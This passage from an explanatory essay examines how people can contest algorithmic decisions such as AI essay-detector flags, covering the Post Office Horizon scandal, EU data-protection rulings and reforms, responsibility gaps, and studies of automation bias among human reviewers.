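Finally, the person needs a *reviewer able to change the result*. If the university's appeal officer may only confirm that the score was above 0.90, the student's drafts cannot help, however convincing they are. In the Houston district, the obstacle was technical. Each teacher's score depended on many other teachers' results, so correcting one score could have meant rerunning the whole analysis and changing the rest. A district that uses such scores needs a way to set aside one teacher's score without recalculating everyone's.

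### Why a score is hard to rebut

An alibi can rebut the claim that a person committed a crime, but not the claim that people like him often do. If a program gives a man a 60% chance of reoffending, he can show that he has been at work every day since his release. That doesn't refute the figure, which describes everyone with his score, because the program's designers already expected four in ten of them not to reoffend.

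A person can contest a score by arguing that their record is wrong, that the program put them in the wrong group, or that it left out something important, such as a sister who drives them to work. If the data are right and the program is well calibrated, only the last argument is likely to be available. Improving the score therefore makes it fairer on average but leaves people who don't fit the pattern with fewer grounds to contest it.

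A student flagged by an essay detector is in a better position, because the finding concerns something she is supposed to have done. She can offer another explanation for the text, perhaps by showing that the essays she wrote at school have the same style. But she has to prove that she didn't cheat, and whether she can depends on how she works. If she writes in a program that saves every change, she has hundreds of dated versions to show, while a student who writes by hand and types up the final draft has almost nothing, even though she is no more likely to have cheated.

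The university can remove much of this difficulty by making its own case first. If it alleges that she used a model and gives evidence other than the score, she can answer that evidence. If it has only the score, it has grounds to ask her questions, and if she answers badly, her answers are evidence that she can also dispute.

When a prediction leads to no finding, the person may have no accusation to answer. A man refused bail can't prove that he would have come back to court. He can contest the information about him, the weight the judge gave it, and whether a 30% risk is high enough to hold someone in jail. The last is an argument about policy, and he should be able to make it even if he accepts the estimate.

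### Four things to dispute

"The computer is wrong" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence and a different person to put it right.

| What she disputes | What the student might argue | What could settle it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | The detector analysed somebody else's essay | The upload records | Whoever keeps the file |
| The model | The detector flags too many people who learned English as adults | Tests on many essays | The company, or the university by no longer using it |
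| Its application to her | The detector is usually right, but she really does write like this | Her earlier work, an interview | A reviewer who may look beyond the score |
| The rule | A score above 0.90 shouldn't be enough for a finding | Argument about fairness and the cost of errors | The committee that made the rule |

Appeal systems usually handle disputes over simple factual errors best, because a wrong name or date is easy to check and correct. They can miss other kinds of dispute. When claimants won Robodebt appeals, the department treated each case as a dispute about how the averaging rule had been applied, although the tribunal's reasoning applied to the rule itself.

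A dispute about the model is the hardest for one person to win. Even a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand can wrongly flag a student, so her own case can't show that the detector is unreliable. She would need results for other students, which only the university or the company has. If they regularly published error rates for different groups of students and the number of flags staff later withdrew, she could cite those figures. Publication would also help students with the same complaint find each other.

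A university could also let the student or an adviser run the system on her older essays. She wouldn't have to understand the code, and the company wouldn't have to publish it.

### The presumption that a computer works

Sub-postmasters, who ran branches for the British Post Office, had only their own accounts to use in disputing a computer system. The Horizon software, supplied by Fujitsu, sometimes showed cash shortfalls at their branches. Their contracts made them responsible for most losses, and many paid the difference from their savings. When they reported the problem, the Post Office told some of them that nobody else was having it. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

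English law had made these cases harder to defend. A 1984 statute required anyone who wanted to use a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this burdensome and unnecessary, partly because it believed most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data entered. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

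To rebut the presumption, defendants needed evidence that Horizon had faults. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of those faults, and a defendant who couldn't already point to a fault had trouble persuading a court to order disclosure of the records. Before her trial in 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for information about errors. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and she went to prison while pregnant.

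Sub-postmasters finally got the evidence when more than 550 of them sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained many bugs and that these could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Reform of the presumption took longer to begin. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible reforms in January 2025, when the presumption still applied. The case for keeping some version of it is that almost every trial now involves phone records, emails or card payments, and prosecutors can't call an engineer to vouch for each one. But a shortfall that exists only in one company's accounts is much harder to check than the timestamp on a text message, which a second phone can confirm. Before presuming that a computer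 worked, courts could require the party relying on it to disclose its known faults, its audits and any power to alter the records from outside. That would be a small burden for the owner of a reliable system who keeps proper records.

A university adopts a similar presumption when it treats a detector's output as correct until the student disproves it, or when it makes her explain a high score before anyone has told her the false positive rate.

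### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR provides several of the things a person needs to contest a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Under those two exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If EU or national law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

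The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a lender can buy a score from a credit agency and have an employee sign the refusal. The lender can then say that a person decided, and the agency can say that it only supplied a number. An applicant in Germany faced this problem when a lender turned her down because of a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

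In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The court noted that the applicant would otherwise have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because lenders don't usually know. By the same reasoning, a company that scores essays might be making the decision if universities nearly always follow its scores. The case was about credit, however, and a university that investigates every flag properly would have a good argument that it makes the decision itself.

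A second case concerned how much the person may learn. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. She has to be able to understand the explanation well enough to contest the decision, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs her interests against the agency's.

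The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is useful for credit, because a woman who learns that she would have passed without a particular unpaid bill can check whether the bill was hers. It is less useful for an essay. Telling a student that less regular sentences would have scored 0.60 gives her nothing to check, and it doesn't explain why regular sentences should count as evidence of dishonesty.

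Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of system the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human made the final decision, but it doesn't give her a right to have that decision reviewed. It may not cover essay detectors, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in education refers to detecting prohibited behaviour "during tests".

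The right was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on rules for high-risk systems that the European Commission proposed to delay in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the EU adopted the AI part of this package on 29 June 2026.

### The argument over Article 22

The Digital Omnibus's proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a provision setting out when organisations may make them. It also proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

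Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues in an interview with Vorniceanu (2026) that this would let companies use their own design choices to justify automation. If a lender builds its service with nobody to read applications, automated refusals become "necessary" to run it.

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, moved back towards the existing text. In the Council's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency said that its draft preserved the ban with limited exceptions. The easier test for contracts survived only in recital 38, part of the explanatory text that precedes a law's articles. Under that recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without full automation. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no changes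 to either passage.

Governments agreed the Council's final negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. It probably does the same to Article 22, since neither SCL's summary nor White's in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions any change to automated decisions. If so, European lenders could automate more refusals than a strict reading of current law allows, but applicants would keep their right to contest them. Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported in late October that Parliament had no position yet and that the proposal had attracted more than 1,000 amendments.

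A less noticed change to the rules on requesting personal data could matter as much to someone preparing an appeal, because people often get their evidence by asking an organisation for the data it holds about them. According to the Council's June note, some governments suggested letting organisations refuse a request if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was excessive or abusive. The presidency warned that this would affect people's rights and lead to more disputes. Under the October mandate, an organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention to refuse a request, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The law firm's example is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

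A student who asks once for the records behind an accusation is not abusing her right to see her data, even if she wants to win her appeal rather than protect her privacy. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the EU's data protection authorities objected to treating requests made for reasons other than privacy as abuse. They were right, because that rule would make it easiest to refuse the people with the strongest reason to see their data.

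### What review costs

Adding a human appeal to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen and why it doesn't settle whether people should be able to appeal. The university's detector flagged 98 essays, 80 written by machines and 18 by honest students. Suppose all 98 students appeal.

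| Reviewer | Honest students cleared | Machine-written essays cleared | Wrong results among the 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 18 | 0 of 80 | 18 |
| Careful, with drafts and interviews | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Hurried and lenient | 11 | 24 | 31 |
| Almost always follows the score | 1 | 4 | 21 |

The careful reviewer nearly halves the errors. The hurried reviewer makes many more errors overall, saving 11 students from a false finding but letting 24 guilty students off. Anyone who thinks a false finding is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed one should still prefer this reviewer to none. The reviewer who defers to the score is the worst value, because the university pays for an appeal system that clears only one honest student in 18 and lets it tell the other 17 that a person has considered their cases. Research on human reviewers suggests that such deference is a real danger.

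Giving the reviewer better evidence therefore helps more than adding another appeal in which somebody else looks at the same score. Gathering that evidence takes time, however, and the delay can do harm, as when the Australian nursing student had to apply for jobs under suspicion. A university can reduce that harm by leaving the mark and transcript unchanged until it has decided, as the billing law requires for disputed charges. This isn't always possible. A social worker who has reason to think a child is in danger has to visit before the parents can contest the score that prompted the visit, though they should be able to contest anything she then records about them.

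Openness may also help people to cheat. If the university tells each accused student which sentences raised her score, some will learn to rewrite similar sentences next time. This is a reason not to publish a detector's every weakness, but a poor one for withholding the information from someone already facing a penalty. As a compromise, a panel or an independent expert could examine the details without releasing them to every student, following the Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets. Drafts and a conversation about the argument are also harder to fake than prose style, so a university that relies on them has less need for secrecy.

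An appeal system corrects errors only for people who use it, and they tend to have time, confidence and someone to advise them. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the findings are right. In Michigan, most of the software's unappealed findings turned out to lack adequate evidence.

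## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the student appeals and the panel clears her. By then she has missed her graduation and lost a job offer, and she asks who is responsible. The software company says it only supplied a score. The tutor says she followed the procedure, and the committee that wrote the procedure says it never saw the case.

They may all be telling the truth, because "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* begins with a list of them by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished between causing a harm, being legally liable for it, and having the duties of a role. Four questions matter for the student.

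| Question | In her case | Could the answer be "nobody"? |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the decision? | Her prose style, the detector, the threshold and the tutor who sent the letter | No |
| Who is to blame? | Anyone who acted carelessly or in bad faith | Yes |
| Who is liable? | Anyone the law requires to compensate her | Yes, if the law gives her no claim |
| Who has to explain it? | The university, or someone it appoints | Only if the university lets it be |

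*Answerability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to give reasons for a decision and bear its consequences, for example by correcting the record. Someone can have this duty even when nobody deserves blame. A new head of department may have to explain a decision made by her predecessor. Similarly, in some countries a dog's owner must pay for a bite however carefully she kept the dog.

### The responsibility gap

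Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would cause harms for which we could fairly blame no one. With ordinary machines, responsibility follows control. If a man burns down his house with a candle, it is his fault, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect that. The argument about learning machines has four steps:

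1. It is unjust to blame people for an outcome unless they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. We therefore can't fairly blame either of them for what it does.
4. Nobody else had more control, so nobody is to blame.

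Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. The manufacturer didn't program this mistake, and the building's owner didn't tell the system to make it.

Matthias thinks that we can't do without such machines and that human supervision is often impossible or too expensive. If a pathologist were available to check every result from a program that detects lung cancer, nobody would need the program. A university does have tutors who could check a detector's results, but the detector saves them little time if they have to investigate every essay.

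The second step fits the lift better than it fits most essay detectors or language models, which usually stay the same until the company updates them. Before accusing anyone, a university can test a fixed version on essays it knows people wrote, though it still may not learn why one essay scores 0.93. MiDAS and Robodebt didn't learn at all, so their designers could have worked out whom they would harm. The people harmed still waited years for an explanation, so unpredictability can't be the only reason that nobody answers for a machine's decisions.

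### Filling the gap

Whoever puts a system into use controls that choice and can be blamed for it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without an adequate warning, but treats this as a separate point. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical knowledge because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors.

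A university can't know in advance which honest students its detector will flag, but if it knows the detector's false positive rate, it can predict roughly how many. If it then sends a misconduct letter for every flag, it has chosen to accuse those students and is to blame for doing so.

The choice may also have been a good one. Suppose the university tested the detector, looked at drafts, interviewed every flagged student and still punished an innocent one who interviewed badly. Perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a careful jury believes an honest but mistaken witness. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society bears the loss. But the innocent student still needs someone to correct her record and explain what went wrong.

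Compensation doesn't require blame either. Under *strict liability*, someone has to pay for a harm even if they weren't at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommended it for defective consumer software and for software that greatly affects people. The student wouldn't have to find out who had been careless, and the company would have a reason to reduce errors even if it could predict only how often they would happen.

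But Nissenbaum also wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation, because a payment can end the search for what went wrong. The Australian government agreed to its first Robodebt settlement before it set up the Royal Commission that explained the scheme.

An institution can also answer for a decision as a whole. Nissenbaum describes a "problem of many hands", in which programmers, managers and users each contribute to a harm, and the person whose mistake made it likely is seldom the one who directly caused it. A university has the files, can change its rules and still exists after the staff involved have left, so it can answer for everyone's part in the decision. Everyone may then treat the matter as closed. But as the philosopher John Ladd pointed out, one person's responsibility doesn't cancel another's, so the university can apologise to the student and still investigate whether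 its committee ignored a warning.

### A duty that continues

Moor thought that a computer could cause an outcome but couldn't be morally or legally responsible for it ("One cannot sue a computer"). People who delegate a decision to a computer are therefore responsible for continuing to ask what it is competent to do, what evidence there is of that competence, and why it should decide instead of a person. Moor feared that economic incentives would discourage them from asking.

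A detector that passed its tests in 2023 may do worse on essays written in 2026, and a university that bought it to save time may find its staff spending that time on appeals. Anyone who could have discovered such a problem but never checked is to blame for not checking, even if they couldn't have predicted the error in a particular student's case.

The duty needs to belong to a specific person or body, because if it belongs to "people" in general, nobody in particular has neglected it. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguishes between overriding a computer in a single case and reviewing its performance periodically. A tutor can override the computer in one case, but only a committee or an office with access to many cases can carry out the periodic review.

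### A finding that nobody asserts

A probability makes it easier for everyone to avoid answering for the result. The company claims only that the essay scored 0.93, which is true even if the student is innocent. The tutor reports that "the system found" misconduct, although it produced only a probability, so the student faces an accusation that no person has made.

If a classmate says she watched the student paste in text from a chatbot, and this didn't happen, her statement is false, whereas the student's innocence doesn't prove a score of 0.93 wrong in the same way. The panel can also ask the classmate where she was sitting and whether she has a grudge.

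The company and the committee can divide the work, with the company answering for the error rates it advertises and the committee for the threshold. But somebody also has to answer for the statement that this student cheated. The SCHUFA judgment partly closed a similar gap in responsibility between credit agencies and lenders.

One remedy is to require a named member of staff to write the finding in the first person, for example "I find that this student used a language model for this essay, knowing that the rules forbade it", and to give the evidence for each part. The student would then have someone to question. A tutor who had only the score would also have to notice that she had no evidence that the student knew the rules.

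Naming someone as responsible doesn't achieve much if that person only follows the software's rules, as Michigan's staff did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. A tutor who has one afternoon to review 98 flags and no power to drop a case doesn't meet this condition, even if she signs the decision.

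*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. A driver can at least check the mirror before approving, while a tutor who sees only a score has nothing to check.

### What people do with machine advice

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the software's output and sign off. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, can make this review worthless. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

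In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, some with advice from a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reports that their choices matched moderately biased advice and were only slightly less biased than severely biased advice. They chose the candidates the advice favoured up to 90% of the time.

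In this experiment, as in many interpretive judgements, the evidence didn't clearly favour either answer and the advice could decide the outcome. Most other experiments have studied doctors, whose diagnoses researchers can mark as right or wrong.

Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group's suggestions contained no errors, while the researchers had planted errors in three of the other group's six. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%.

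The doctors didn't simply copy the advice. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1% in the group given some advice with planted errors. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the second group was still right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model. That may explain some of their resistance to the errors.

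*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

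Showing reviewers a model's reasoning may not help them catch its mistakes. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the effect of biased answers on them. A university that gives its tutors two pages of fluent reasons with each accusation shouldn't assume that the tutors will spot the bad ones.

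People can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of 50 American doctors had access to a language model. They scored 76%, while those using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions to fit a new risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned towards their old habits. Adding a person therefore doesn't reliably produce either the machine's accuracy or independent judgement.

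### When the reviewer takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies require people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they can't do well. They also make doubtful systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. When a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, software vendors and the police chief blamed the people who had used the software. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) adds that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

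Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control over the technology, and so protect its reputation.

Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, who in 1979 switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Part of its core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the display the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

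In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. She may well have deserved some blame, since investigators questioned whether she had been watching her phone. But Uber had given her the job of sitting idle for long periods and then reacting in an instant, which people are known to do badly.

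Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the cause.

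If a tutor signs a misconduct letter based on a detector's result and the finding proves false, the university can say that she should have checked. Britain's sub-postmasters were worse off, since they took the blame for losses that existed only in the software. There is still a good case for naming a person, provided she answers only for what she could control. The committee that bought the detector, set the threshold and gave her ten minutes per case should put its own name to those choices.

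Green would go further and move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could begin. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, but the hardest questions would go to people who can still decide not to use the system.

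### When review helps

Review has improved decisions when people had a specific reason to doubt the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models from different developers. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

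The method depends on the other models detecting the error. If all the models shared a bias against the prose of people who learned English as adults, the method would give no warning for the students who most needed a careful reviewer.

Expertise helps too, as the mammogram experiment showed, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a model when they have had AI training or collaborate with it. But the trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when the advice they received from a model was wrong.

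Reviewers also defer more the harder it is to check the advice independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Claims about what someone intended are especially hard to check. A university can make checking easier by giving the tutor the student's drafts and messages, and asking her to write down her own view before she sees the score. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on misconduct cases, so the university would have to find out whether it works.

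The university could test its tutors with the method the researchers used on doctors. From time to time, it could add essays of known authorship to the tutors' caseload, give some of those essays false scores, and count how many the tutors reject. No real student would be at risk. The test would cover only who wrote the essay, not what the student intended. But if tutors confirm nearly every false score, the university will know that their signatures add almost nothing, and it will have no excuse for blaming them when a real finding is wrong.
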